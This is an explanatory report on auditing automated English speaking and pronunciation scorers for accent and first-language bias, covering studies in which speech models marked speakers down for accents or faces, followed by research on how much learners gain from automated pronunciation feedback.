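For pupils in grades 9 to 12, the human ratings differed between matched L1 groups by an average of 0.196 standard deviations, regardless of which group scored higher. ETS and other testing organisations conventionally treat a difference below 0.17 as weak and one of 0.25 or more as strong, so this was moderate. BERT's scores differed by only 0.025 more. An audit that used the ratings as its measure of ability would have measured only that extra 0.025 and missed the difference of about 0.2 that BERT had reproduced from the human ratings.

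In the older age group, pupils from nearly every other background did better in speaking than Spanish speakers with similar reading, writing and listening results. In grades 2 and 3, speakers of Marshallese and of Mayan languages did worse. These differences are not necessarily due to prejudice, because some groups may speak English better or worse than their results in the other skills suggest, for example if they have more or fewer chances to talk to English speakers.

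BERT's results also count against the idea that raters were reacting only to how the pupils sounded. BERT had no access to the audio, yet its scores showed the same differences, so the pupils' words must also have differed. Raters might still have been prejudiced if pupils with a particular accent also tended to use particular words. Experiments that change the accent but keep the words the same are a better test of rater prejudice.

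Matching speakers on other skills can also make a fair pronunciation scorer look biased, because a person can read English very well and still be hard to understand. If many people in one group learned English mainly from books, they would get lower pronunciation scores than the people they were matched with, and the audit would show a bias against them.

### Looking inside the scorer

A scorer may contain information about a speaker's L1 without using it. Recognising an accent may even help software work out which words the person said. In *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), of the University of Cambridge, tested whether scorers use L1 information or only contain it.

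They studied two scorers of general speaking ability. One used BERT and worked from transcripts, and the other used Whisper and worked from the audio as well. Their main data came from a business English test in which 1,657 people answered questions about themselves and examiners scored them from 0 to 6. For Dutch speakers, the method works like this:

1. Run everyone's answers through the scorer and save the list of numbers that it produces at an inner layer, before it works out the final score.
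2. Train a simple classifier to separate Dutch speakers from everyone else using only those numbers. If it does better than guessing, the layer encodes whether someone is Dutch. The classifier also gives a direction in which the numbers become "more Dutch".
3. For each speaker, calculate the direction in which the numbers would have to change to raise the score fastest.
4. Compare the two directions. The measure is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them.

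A result of 1 means that the directions are at right angles, so making the numbers slightly more Dutch would not change the score. The same change would raise the score if the result were below 1 and lower it if the result were above 1.

Suppose a layer has just two numbers for each speaker, one for fluency and one that is high only for Dutch speakers, and the final score depends only on fluency. The classifier would identify every Dutch speaker, but the result in the last step would be 1 because the scorer does not use the L1 information it encodes.

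Labroo and colleagues tested two layers near the end of each scorer. Dutch and Gujarati were the only L1s that the classifier could pick out well enough in both layers of the text scorer to allow a comparison:

| | Dutch | Gujarati |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners' average score, compared with everyone else's | +0.82 | −0.45 |
| Text scorer, earlier layer | 0.91 | 1.03 |
| Text scorer, later layer | 0.52 | 1.10 |
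| Audio scorer, earlier layer | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Audio scorer, later layer | 0.89 | 1.04 |

The audio scorer encoded L1 much more strongly than the text scorer. The classifier was right about 89% of the time for both languages in the audio scorer's earlier layer and between 59% and 66% of the time in the text scorer, while guessing would give 50%. Yet the text scorer's results were further from 1, especially for Dutch. Labroo and colleagues conclude that encoding an L1 is not in itself evidence of bias.

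The 0.52 does not prove that the text scorer favours Dutch speakers unfairly. The examiners had given them much higher scores than everyone else, and a classifier that reads transcripts may have identified them partly by their good English. In that case, the "Dutch" direction would partly represent good English, which ought to raise the score. Training the classifier on Dutch and other speakers with the same examiner scores would reduce this problem, but it would not reveal a bias that the examiners shared.

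Labroo and colleagues describe the audio scorer's results as close to 1 for every L1 and demographic group, which seems a little generous for Dutch in the later layer. In that layer, the results for being at or above A2, B1 and B2, which the score is supposed to depend on, were 0.88 or 0.89. By this measure, the scorer was about as sensitive to whether a speaker was Dutch as to their level of English.

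The result also depends on the method. The text scorer's figure for Dutch rose from 0.52 to 0.92 when the team first converted the numbers into a longer list made up mostly of zeros, a step that often makes a neural network easier to interpret. They think the conversion lost some of the information that affects the score, and they found the original numbers more useful for measuring bias.

Some evidence suggests that the basic approach works. Labroo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which researchers deliberately built an L1 bias into a simpler scorer and then detected it this way. But their own study covers two L1s, one kind of test and general speaking scores. The sound of an accent is much more relevant to pronunciation scores, so their findings for the audio scorer may not apply to a pronunciation scorer.

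### Recognisers and human listeners

If a speech recogniser has a higher word error rate for one group, the cause may be its training data, or the group's speakers may be harder for anyone to understand. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need human transcriptions of the same recordings.

*Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* (2026), a study from Northern Arizona University, used Apple's Siri and Google Assistant to transcribe three sets of recordings, from 12, 60 and 40 speakers. In the largest set, people with Chinese, Indian, Spanish and South African accents read aloud. In the set of 40, speakers of Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Spanish gave answers to the TOEFL test, which five human experts also transcribed. The software's accuracy varied with the speaker's first language, but the experts' accuracy did not show this bias.

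This suggests that the software had trouble with accents that people could understand. The evidence is limited, however. The forty speakers had four L1s, which is about ten per group if the groups were equal, and a real difference in the experts' results could easily go unnoticed in groups that small. The experts may also have been more used to L2 accents than most listeners are. Voice assistants are built for short commands, so their accuracy is a poor guide to Whisper's.

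Unequal transcription accuracy does not always lead to unequal scores. In the American school study, Amazon's transcription service got 26% of words wrong for Vietnamese speakers in grades 9 to 12 and 9% for Arabic speakers. But the automated scores for both groups stayed close to the human ones, and Kwako (2023) concludes in *Mitigating Gender and L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment* that the differences in transcription did not bias the speaking scores. BERT was scoring what the pupils said, which a few wrong words may not change much. A pronunciation score based on the recogniser's confidence is more likely to be biased by unequal recognition.

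### What an adequate audit would report

Auditors should report how many speakers were in each group, because a finding of "no significant bias" means little if the group was small. Uehara checked an automated fluency scorer separately for each L1, with groups of 4 to 20 speakers. For the Taiwanese group, the confidence interval for the correlation with human ratings ran from −.16 to .85, so the scorer could have been anywhere from useless to excellent for these speakers. Uehara sensibly makes no claim about whether the scorer is fair.

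The same applies to b1. With a scorer as accurate as Duolingo's and one score per person, the margin of error is about ±0.20 for a group of 30, ±0.12 for a group of 93 and ±0.05 for a group of 500. An audit with 30 speakers per group would usually miss a bias of 0.15, even though a bias of that size would fail another tenth of the borderline speakers. Under the convention above, this bias would count as weak, so an audit should report the size of b1 and its margin of error rather than just a label.

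The audit should also report errors at the cut scores that institutions use. b1 is an average over all levels, and a scorer may score a group's weaker speakers too high and its stronger ones too low. If these errors cancel out, b1 is zero, but a university with a high cut score will still turn away people it should have accepted. For each group, the audit should give the share of capable speakers who fail and the share of weaker speakers who pass.

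Checking for bias near the cut score requires more data than calculating an overall average. In a typical group of 93 people, only about 14 will be between 0.1 and 0.5 standard deviations above a cut score set at the average. If a third of those 14 fail, the margin of error on that failure rate is about 25 percentage points either way. A test provider could get more data by recruiting more speakers near the cut score or combining several years of results.

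Finally, an audit needs a criterion other than ratings. For a score meant to reflect intelligibility, the obvious choice is the share of words that listeners write down correctly. This share replaces the rating in the regression, which otherwise stays the same. If listeners understand French speakers as well as everyone else but the scorer marks them 0.3 standard deviations lower, b1 will be −0.3 whether or not the raters marked them down by the same amount.

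The criterion has to be reliable too, or the scorer will appear biased against any group with a lower average. If each speaker's intelligibility were measured from a single sentence, with a reliability of .5, a real difference of 0.48 between two groups would produce a b1 of about −0.24 even with a perfect scorer. The auditor would need transcriptions of many sentences from each speaker, or at least an estimate of the criterion's reliability to correct the result.

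## Experiments that change the accent and keep the words

An audit of real test takers compares people who said different things. It therefore needs some measure of how well each of them spoke, such as a human rating, and any bias in that measure distorts the result. Researchers don't need such a measure if they give a scorer the same script in several accents. If it rates the content of an answer 6 out of 7 in an American accent and 5 in a Nigerian one, the difference is an error, because the words are identical.

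A simple model of a score shows what the method removes:

score = script + accent + voice + recording quality + random error

Both versions use the same script, so its effect cancels out when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. This also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1, mostly because scripts differ in quality, and the scores for the two versions of a script correlate at .8. With 200 scripts in each accent, the margin of error on the average gap is about ±0.20 if the accents get different scripts and ±0.09 if they get the same ones.

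The other terms cancel only if the researcher keeps them constant too, and each design leaves some of them free to vary:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What else could cause a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Real test takers with equal human ratings | The rating | Bias in the ratings, different answers, microphones |
| Synthetic voices reading one script | The words and the recording conditions | Faults in the synthetic speech, speed, rhythm |
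| People reading one script | The words | Voice, reading skill, microphones |
| One recording shown with different faces | All the sound | Other differences between the pictures |

### The University of Washington experiment

In *The Cost of Sounding Different*, Ahia and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington ran a same-script experiment on four general-purpose speech language models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-Audio 1.5, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Omni. They used synthetic voices in five accents and added a check with 52 human speakers. The models rated delivery and content separately, each from 1 to 7.

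American and British voices got the highest ratings, and Chinese and Nigerian voices the lowest. The models marked down content as well as delivery, although the words were the same. They also rated some speech as unclear even though they could transcribe it accurately.

The lower delivery ratings are the hardest to interpret, because delivery depends partly on sound, which did change. The words stayed the same, so the change in sound alone does not justify lower content ratings. Misrecognised words could explain them, but the accurate transcripts make that unlikely. It seems more likely that the accent affected the model's overall assessment of the speaker, which then influenced both ratings.

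Suppose an accent lowers a speaker's delivery score by 0.6 points and their content score by 0.3. If the final score is the average of the two, it falls by 0.45 points. If a developer dropped delivery from the final score, the accent would still lower it by 0.3 points, through a content score that isn't meant to measure pronunciation.

Developers can repair content ratings fairly easily by giving the model a transcript instead of the recording. The clarity judgements matter more for validity because the model needs the audio to rate clarity, and clarity is close to what a pronunciation score is supposed to measure. A university that reads "unclear" in a report on an applicant will assume that people would have trouble understanding them. If the model recovered every word and still called the speech unclear, failing to recognise words does not explain its judgement.

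The model's lower clarity ratings could still be right for human listeners. Won's study of Korean children found that strong speech recognisers make almost no errors on some speech that people find hard to follow, so an accurate transcript from a model is only weak evidence that people would understand. "Unclear" could also refer to listening effort rather than missed words. To settle this, people from the intended audience could transcribe the same recordings and rate how hard they were to follow. If they transcribe all five accents equally well and find them equally easy, the lower ratings are bias. If they struggle with some of the voices, the model's rating may be reasonable, though its own transcript doesn't support it.

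People can show the same mismatch between how they rate speech and how accurately they understand it. *Comprehension under threat* describes research in which university instructors with more negative attitudes to international students' language skills rated second-language speech as less comprehensible, but transcribed it about as accurately as other instructors did.

### Other explanations for the gaps

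A test of public speaking might reasonably count prosody when scoring delivery, because two readings of the same script can differ in speed, pauses and stress, and some of these choices make a talk easier to follow. The Chinese voices could therefore deserve part of a lower rating. A researcher could test this by giving the American voice the speed and pauses of the Chinese one. If its rating drops to match, timing explains the gap. If its rating barely changes, the model is reacting to something else, such as individual sounds or the identity of the accent.

 

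The wording of the instructions may also affect scores. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026), native speakers of English and of Japanese rated synthetic voices with American and Japanese accents under four differently worded instructions. The American accent got higher ratings under all four. But asking for "human-likeness" instead of "naturalness" generally raised the Japanese accent's ratings and lowered the American accent's, while asking for "naturalness as native speech" lowered the Japanese accent's ratings. A word like "delivery" in a scoring prompt may similarly lead the scorer to apply a native standard that the prompt doesn't state. An easy test would be to score the same recordings again with a prompt about how easily an international audience could follow them.

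Synthetic speech also has its own faults. *An evaluation study of consonants in synthetic speech* (2026) compared consonants in human and computer-generated voices. Of 4,231 statistical tests on voice-cloning systems, 39% showed a significant difference, and the share was over half for fricatives, the hissing consonants such as "s", "f" and "th". The differences were mostly modest, with an average effect size of 0.19. At that size, in a random pair of one human and one cloned example, the one from the group with generally higher values would be higher about 60% of the time.

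Faults like these bias the experiment only if the speech generator is better at some accents than others, and there is some evidence that this happens. In *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026), listeners rated the naturalness of human recordings about the same whether or not they shared the speaker's accent, but they favoured their own accent once the researchers included synthetic samples. The researchers suspect that the generators, most of which were trained mainly on American English, produced speech that suited American listeners better. A synthetic Nigerian voice might therefore get a low rating partly because it is a poor imitation of a Nigerian speaker.

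Ahia and colleagues avoid this problem by using 52 human speakers instead of a speech generator. But people who share an accent still differ in pitch, confidence, reading skill and microphone. If the speakers were spread evenly, there would be about ten per accent. If the average ratings of speakers with the same accent had a standard deviation of half a point, the margin of error on the gap between two accents would be about ±0.44 points. Reducing it would require more speakers, not more scripts per speaker, because each voice's peculiarities would recur in every script.

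*VIBE* (2026) gives more evidence from human recordings, although it studied models' open-ended answers rather than pronunciation ratings. The researchers measured how much the answers changed with the speaker's accent, then repeated the test on a second set of recordings with 24 speakers, different L1s and different sentences. The models ranked similarly for bias in both tests (rank correlation .76), so the tendency to react to accents seems to be a property of the model and not just of one set of recordings.

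The size of the effect depended heavily on the task. On the second collection, the average bias was 8.25 when models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model with little accent bias in one task will be fair in another. The low figure for candidates does not contradict Ahia and colleagues' result, because the models in their study gave numerical ratings.

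A coarse rating scale can also hide differences between accents. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) used cloned voices to give models the same requests in six accents, then assessed how helpful the replies were. Accent had no significant overall effect on the 2,880 scores from 1 to 5, many of which were 3. But when a judge had to choose the better of two replies, those given to the Eastern European voice won only 31.6% of the time and lost to those for every other accent. An auditor who finds no difference on a five-point scale should therefore try direct comparisons before concluding that a scorer is fair.

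Averaging ratings across men and women can also hide a gap. The ANU's *Unfair accent bias making hiring harsh on women* describes research in which 153 listeners rated 30 voices for employability. Women with non-Anglo accents were rated lowest and Anglo women highest, above Anglo men. An average across both sexes would therefore understate the accent penalty for women.

### From general models to pronunciation scorers

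The four models in the Washington experiment are general-purpose systems, whereas test companies mostly use scorers trained for the job. Duolingo's scorer, for example, was trained on human pronunciation ratings and does not rate content, so it cannot repeat the content error. It could still penalise an accent more or less heavily than Gemini does. The experiment is direct evidence of what can happen when schools, employers or app developers ask a general model to rate a speaker, and it is a reason to test dedicated scorers in the same way.

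A test of a dedicated scorer would need one change. Equal content ratings are the right target when the words are the same, but equal pronunciation scores are not, because pronunciation is what differs. A speaker who says "correct" for "collect" should lose marks even though the script is identical. The researcher should therefore hold intelligibility constant too, by choosing recordings that the intended listeners transcribe equally well:

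| Invented example | Words listeners got right | Scorer's rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| American voice | 97% | 6.1 |
| Chinese voice A | 97% | 5.3 |
| Chinese voice B | 86% | 5.0 |

If the score is meant to reflect intelligibility, voice A's loss of 0.8 points is a penalty for accent, while some of voice B's loss is deserved. Comparing the average of the two Chinese voices with the American one would mix the accent penalty with the deserved loss.

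Google and OpenAI have released newer models than the ones Ahia and colleagues tested, so those results cannot establish how current models behave. The newer models are not necessarily fairer. Repeating the experiment on them would be fairly cheap because it needs no new human ratings.

### Hearing an accent because of a face

A researcher can also keep the recording the same and change only who the listener thinks is speaking. *Comprehension under threat* describes an experiment in which people judged the same passage of standard American English as more accented and harder to understand when they saw an Asian face than when they saw a white one. Kang and Rubin (2009) study this effect in *Reverse Linguistic Stereotyping*, where beliefs about a speaker's group distort how people judge the speech. In ordinary linguistic stereotyping, people hear a low-prestige accent and think less of the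 speaker.

Kang and Rubin developed a procedure for measuring how much listeners' beliefs about a speaker affect the accent ratings they give. It takes the difference between two ratings of the same recording. If someone rates the accent as 3 when they think the speaker is American and 5 when they think the speaker is Chinese, the difference of 2 comes from the listener. A test company could use a measure like this when choosing raters. Kang and Rubin also considered listeners' contact with other cultures, such as the proportion of their friends who were non-native speakers.

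Seeing a speaker's face has an inconsistent effect on how listeners judge speech. *Do faces speak volumes?* lists several replications, but also studies that found no effect, a reversed effect or an effect only under certain conditions, such as background noise. In *Language Experience Influences Sociolinguistic Development*, the speaker's race affected neither white listeners' accent ratings nor how accurately they transcribed the speech. The researchers suggest that faces may have more influence when each listener encounters several combinations of face and accent, which draws attention to the link. Given these mixed results, Rubin's argument in *Prejudice in Accent Perception* that an assessment of someone's speech may reflect the listener nearly as much as the speaker looks too strong as a general rule.

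Listeners have transcribed Chinese-accented speech in noise more accurately when shown a Chinese face than a white one, perhaps because the face prepared them for the accent. If the Chinese face had made prejudiced people stop listening, it would have reduced their accuracy with this accent too, so expectations must sometimes work differently. According to the title of the Psychonomic Society's *You heard that right*, expectations influence how people judge an accent but not how they perceive it. If that is right, transcription is a safer measure than ratings.

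Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, ran the face experiment on nine models that accept sound and images. They wrote 240 short workplace scripts in English and matching ones in Korean, and generated a male and a female native-sounding voice for each. Each model rated every clip first as audio alone, then with generated portraits of Korean, white and Black people, all in the same grey polo shirt. Ratings ranged from 1 for heavily accented speech to 4 for standard native speech.

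The table gives the change in the average rating of the English clips when the model also received a face:

| Model | Korean face | White face | Black face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.87 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.30 | +0.25 | +0.27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.30 | +0.26 | +0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.04 | +0.19 | +0.21 |
| InteractiveOmni | +0.48 | +0.62 | +0.56 |
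| MiniCPM | −0.08 | +0.12 | −0.08 |
| OmniVinci and two Gemma 3n models | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the speaker down by almost a full level when shown a Korean face, for an accent that was not in the recording. Gemini 3 Flash scored the speaker 0.56 points lower with a Korean face than with a white face. The drop was only 0.30 points relative to no face, which makes the model seem much less biased. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a fairer comparison between generations because it is the same type of model as Gemini 3 Flash. Their results were almost identical, so the newer model was no improvement.

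The zeros do not prove that the other models are fair. A model that gives every clip the same rating would also show no change with any face, but it would be useless for scoring pronunciation. Kim and colleagues note that smaller models sometimes collapse into a single category.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the bias is specific to English, because Gemini 2.5 Pro did not mark down white or Black faces paired with Korean speech. The results for Gemini 3 Flash fit this conclusion less well, because the model rated Korean clips 0.27 points lower with a white face and did not change its ratings with a Korean one. It may associate a language's native speakers with a certain appearance and use the face as a clue. That would resemble the shortcut in which a scorer lowers the marks of people with cheap microphones.

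Lower nativeness ratings did not always come with lower ratings on other measures. In English clips about professional work, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of expertise rose by 5.3 points out of 100 with a Korean face and 4.7 with a white one. In the Washington experiment, by contrast, accented voices also received lower marks for content, but the two results are not directly comparable because they involve different cues (a face and an audible accent) and different ratings (expertise and content).

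Kim and colleagues used only synthetic faces and synthetic voices without an L2 accent, so their experiment cannot show how much a face would change a real learner's score. It does support a precaution for tests that record video to check a candidate's identity, which should not pass that video to the software that scores pronunciation. This would not remove any penalty that the software applies to the accent itself.

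## Classroom and app studies of learning from automated feedback

A scorer that misjudges some speakers may still help them learn, because many learners would otherwise get hardly any speaking practice. Inceoglu and colleagues used recordings of four Taiwanese students in a study of dictation software. The students had two and a half hours of English classes a week, mostly on reading and listening, and none reported speaking English outside class. If a teacher spent all of that time listening to students one at a time, each student in a class of 30 would get five minutes a week.

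Shadiev and Liu (2023), in *Review of research on applications of speech recognition technology*, give the shortage of individual feedback as a reason for using speech recognition. Class time is limited, and a teacher with many students usually can't give feedback to each of them. Software can process speech from the whole class at once and respond within seconds. Learners can also use it at home at any time, without anyone else hearing their mistakes.

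Trials mostly find that learners who practise with automated feedback improve their pronunciation. The evidence is best for the sounds and phrases they practised. There is much less evidence that listeners understand them better in conversation.

### Average gains

*Computer assisted pronunciation training*, a review of 30 studies from 1999 to 2022, describes two meta-analyses, which pool the results of separate trials. Mahdi and Al Khateeb (2019) covered 20 studies of pronunciation software of all kinds. Ngo, Chen and Lai (2024) covered 15 trials in which some learners of English practised with speech recognition and a control group did not. They measured the benefit with Hedges's g:

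g = J × (average final score with software − average final score without) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation pools the two groups, and J is a correction for small samples. With 20 learners in each group, J is 0.98.

The average effect size (g) was 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 1.08. If scores are normally distributed, the average learner who used the software did better than about 75% of the control group. The older meta-analysis found a similar effect of 0.66. Only four of its studies met the criteria for the newer one, so the two are largely independent.

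However, software does not seem to work better than other kinds of training. *A Meta-Analysis of Second Language Phonetic Training* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2025) pooled 65 studies with 2,793 learners and found an effect of 0.76 for phonetic training in general. Training learners to hear sounds had larger effects than training them to produce sounds, but most scoring apps concentrate on production.

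These averages are hard to compare because the control groups differed. It is much harder for software to outperform traditional lessons than to outperform no extra practice. In two of the trials Ngo and colleagues analysed, the control group had traditional lessons. One found a clear advantage for the software after ten sessions, and the other found no significant difference after four weeks. The meta-analysis also used only final scores, so a group that was better from the start would look as if it had learned more.

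Results varied a lot between trials. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Ngo and colleagues estimated, about one in six is below zero, which means that the control group did better. They looked for explanations by grouping the trials:

| Type of trial | Number of trials | Average g |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that explains or locates the error | 8 | 0.86 |
| Only a transcript or "correct/incorrect" | 7 | 0.50 |
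| Measured individual sounds | 10 | 0.82 |
| Measured prosody | 5 | 0.37 |
| Lasted 1–4 weeks | 3 | 0.07 |
| Lasted 5–8 weeks | 4 | 1.01 |
| Lasted 9 weeks or more | 8 | 0.72 |
| Learners practised alone | 11 | 0.44 |
| Learners practised with a peer | 5 | 0.89 |

These differences are suggestive at best. The trials varied so much that the gap between explained errors and plain transcripts has a margin of error of about ±0.7, twice the size of the gap. Some programs in the "explained" group also don't score anything. Praat, for example, displays the sound wave, and the learner or teacher has to interpret it.

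The result for prosody is even less certain because Mahdi and Al Khateeb found the opposite pattern, an effect of 0.89 for prosody and 0.47 for individual sounds. Ngo and colleagues suggest that the videos, music and animation in many of the older studies may have improved learners' prosody in a way speech recognition does not. That is plausible, but with five trials of prosody, chance could also explain much of the difference.

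### Practised phrases and new phrases

Issa and Hahn-Powell (2025), in *Computer-assisted pronunciation training for foreign language learning of grammatical features*, found a large gain after a single session. They built a program to teach a common feminine ending in Arabic, which sounds like "t" in possessive phrases such as "the university library" and like "h" before an adjective, as in "the big university". Twenty students at an American university read 15 phrases aloud, practised them with the program and read them again, all within 30 to 50 minutes. After each attempt, the program showed a transcription, a score, whether the ending was right, and the rule.

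Six other students, who had only their usual classes, recorded the same phrases twice. The table shows the share of endings that each group pronounced correctly:

| Type of phrase | With the program | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Possessive ("t") | 37% → 86% | 43% → 53% |
| Noun and adjective with "the" ("h") | 53% → about 70% | 46% → 50% |
| Noun and adjective without "the" ("h") | 64% → 62% | 56% → 56% |

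The paper gives 86% for the second row as well, but this is probably a misprint. For answers marked right or wrong, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share correct. A share of 86% would give 0.35, but the paper reports 0.46, which fits a share of about 70%.

The 49-point rise for possessive phrases is impressive, but these students did not have to learn a new sound. English speakers can already say "t" and "h", so the program mostly taught them a grammar rule for when to use each. Issa and Hahn-Powell suspect that some students then used "t" too often, which would explain the slight fall in the last row.

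The control group is also a weak comparison. Its improvement on possessive phrases was only three more correct answers out of 30. All six of its members had studied Arabic for at least a year, while 11 of the 20 program users had studied it for three months or less. The control group also did no extra practice, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of spending another half-hour on the phrases.

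Silpachai, Neiriz and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective feedback accuracy and pronunciation improvement*, varied the accuracy of feedback while keeping the practice the same. Thirty Chinese speakers at an American university practised nine pairs of English sounds, such as "v" and "w", in short phrases. They thought a computer was judging them, but a trained phonetician in another room listened to each recording and judged both sounds. Software then randomly changed none, a third or two-thirds of these judgements before the learner saw them. Each learner practised three pairs at each level of accuracy.

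Native English speakers later compared recordings from before and after the session without knowing which was which. They chose the better one and said how confident they were, which gave a score from −4 (much better before) to 4 (much better after). The learners also rated how accurate they thought each version of the feedback was:

| Accuracy of the feedback | Gain on practised phrases | Gain on unpractised phrases | Learners' rating of its accuracy (1–10) |
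|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.38 | 0.02 | 8.1 |
| 66% | 0.35 | −0.02 | 6.8 |
| 33% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 5.9 |

Feedback that was wrong a third of the time worked about as well as perfect feedback, but learners made no gain when it was wrong two-thirds of the time, so repeating the phrases alone was not enough to improve their pronunciation.

None of the versions clearly helped with phrases that the learners had not practised. After practising "v" and "w" in phrases such as "very wild", they were no better at phrases such as "vanishing wealth". Silpachai and colleagues think that one session may have been too short and nine pairs of sounds too many. A longer course might well produce gains that carry over to new phrases. However, an app that measures progress by having learners repeat the same sentences could show steady improvement even when their other speech has hardly changed.

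### Accent, comprehensibility and free speech

Improvements in individual sounds do not always make a speaker easier to understand. In a 15-week classroom trial by García, Nickolai and Jones, some learners of Spanish practised with a web application, while an instructor taught pronunciation to others. The application transcribed their speech, compared it with the intended text and gave a score from 0 to 100%. According to Inceoglu and colleagues' summary, the application group improved more on certain phonemes, but the instructor's group improved more in comprehensibility.

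Evers and Chen found a more encouraging result with a dictation program called Speechnotes. Its users did not differ significantly from a control group in accentedness, but they did better in comprehensibility and in spontaneous speech, which is a good result if the goal is to be understood. Together, the two trials suggest that software can improve comprehensibility, but a good teacher may improve it more.

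Dong, Cucchiarini and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Progress of CALL System Users on Accentedness and Comprehensibility*, found that learners who spent longer practising with a language program made more progress on both measures. The correlation does not prove that practice caused the progress, because keen learners probably practise more and also learn more from films, classes and conversations.

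There is less evidence about spontaneous speech than about reading aloud. Silpachai and colleagues note that pronunciation teaching nearly always improves accuracy in controlled tasks, while the evidence that it improves spontaneous speech is promising but less robust, and is strongest for teaching prosody. Prosody may therefore matter most for conversation, but if Ngo and colleagues are right, speech recognition software helps less with it than with individual sounds.

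### Dictation as practice

Learners can get feedback from software without a pronunciation score by dictating a sentence to a phone and checking whether the right words appear. If a learner means "Please collect the papers" and the screen shows "Please correct the papers", the learner can see the mistake. If "I tink so" comes out as "I think so", the learner can move on. Dictation therefore tends to draw attention to errors that change words, and so it suits the goal of intelligibility better than a score for closeness to a reference accent.

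However, it doesn't explain how to fix a mistake. One of the Taiwanese students needed seven attempts before Google's software recognised "It's time to collect your vote". It transcribed "vote" first as "boat", then "vault", then "road". A phonetician could infer that the first consonant was wrong in the first attempt and the vowel in the second, but a learner may just say the word louder.

Dictation can still work well for a specific sound contrast. Inceoglu and colleagues describe a trial by Liakin, Cardoso and Liakina in which learners practised the French vowels in "tu" and "tout". Those who used speech recognition improved their pronunciation significantly more than those who did the same activities with immediate feedback from a teacher.

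Google's software and human listeners often failed on different words, so some of the Taiwanese students' repeated attempts may have fixed pronunciations that only the software failed to recognise. The most accurate recognisers may transcribe a learner correctly even when people find the learner hard to follow, which leaves the learner with no errors to correct. Teachers can partly avoid this by using single words, or sentences in which either of two similar words makes sense, such as "collect" and "correct" in the sentence about the papers, because the recogniser then can't rely on context.

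### The cost of wrong feedback

In a study by Silpachai and colleagues, participants were already good at the "th" in "think". When altered feedback wrongly marked the sound as incorrect, they kept practising it before recording the phrase again. This practice wasted their time because they already pronounced the sound correctly, and even an incorrect "th" rarely causes misunderstandings.

False alarms can outnumber real corrections even when a scorer is fairly accurate, because most of a learner's sounds are acceptable. Suppose a learner reads a passage with 200 sounds and gets 20 wrong. A strict scorer catches 70% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the good sounds. A lenient scorer catches only 50% of the errors but wrongly flags just 2% of the good sounds. After some months, the learner gets only 8 of the 200 sounds wrong:

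| Scorer and stage | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, 20 errors | 14 | 18 | 44% |
| Lenient, 20 errors | 10 | 4 | 74% |
| Strict, 8 errors | 6 | 19 | 23% |
| Lenient, 8 errors | 4 | 4 | 51% |

At the start, the strict scorer judges 176 of the 200 sounds correctly, or 88%, but 18 of its 32 flags are false alarms. If the learner spends half a minute on each flag, 9 of the 16 minutes go to sounds that were already fine. The feedback gets worse as the learner improves, because there are fewer errors to find but just as many good sounds to flag by mistake.

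Even the correct flags may not all be worth acting on. If listeners would have understood 45% of the mispronounced words anyway, as in the ETS study of marked errors, only about 8 of the strict scorer's first 32 flags mark words that listeners would not have understood. A learner preparing for a test with a similar scorer might still want to fix the other mispronunciations.

The lenient scorer looks better for everyday practice, although it misses half of the errors. If it misses them at random, an error that a learner makes in ten words has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being missed every time. But a scorer that always accepts "correct" for "collect" will never help the learner with that problem, and its praise may convince them that they don't have it.

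The same distinction limits what developers can conclude from the result for 66% accuracy. In that experiment the errors were random, and each target sound came up in ten recordings. If each judgement has a two in three chance of being right, there is about a 79% chance that most of the ten are right, so a learner can pick up whether they are generally saying the sound correctly. But a scorer that always wrongly rejects a French speaker's "th" will be wrong about all ten recordings.

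Learners can't be relied on to notice when feedback is wrong. Silpachai and colleagues' participants rated the worst feedback less accurate than the best, but they still gave it 5.9 out of 10 for accuracy even though two-thirds of it was wrong. The researchers point out that learners are often unsure of their own pronunciation and may blame themselves for the software's errors.

### Motivation and anxiety

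Inceoglu and colleagues review several studies reporting that learners like practising with speech recognition, partly because they can speak more without feeling anxious. In one, learners used a program for role-plays over two weeks and particularly valued its immediate feedback. In another, most learners of French thought dictation gave a believable indication of how intelligible they were.

However, learners can get frustrated when a phone repeatedly misrecognises their speech. Half the participants in a 2016 study by McCrocklin were frustrated by poor recognition or inconvenience. In a 2020 study by Chen, Inceoglu and Lim, learners rated the usefulness of dictation at 4.9 out of 10 on average, and only 22% intended to keep using it for pronunciation. When asked why it had not worked well, 71.5% blamed both the technology and their own pronunciation, 22.5% the technology alone and 6% only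 themselves. Today's recognisers make fewer mistakes, so learners would probably be less frustrated now.

Enjoyment is also a poor guide to learning. Issa and Hahn-Powell describe a study in which learners used software to practise Dutch word order aloud. Those who received feedback liked the system more than those who did not, but they learned no more. A teacher's correction is not necessarily more stressful than a machine's. Silpachai and colleagues cite research in which learners became less anxious about speaking English when teachers corrected them.

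### What apps offer and how teachers can use it

Downloadable apps often give less helpful feedback than the programs in these trials. Walesiak and Talley (2025), in *Feedback Mechanisms in Pronunciation and Speech Coaching Apps*, examined 42 apps for English. Most feedback was a right-or-wrong verdict, a position on a scale or a bare number, and it mainly concerned individual sounds. A learner who gets 63% for "Thursday" knows that something is wrong but not how to fix it.

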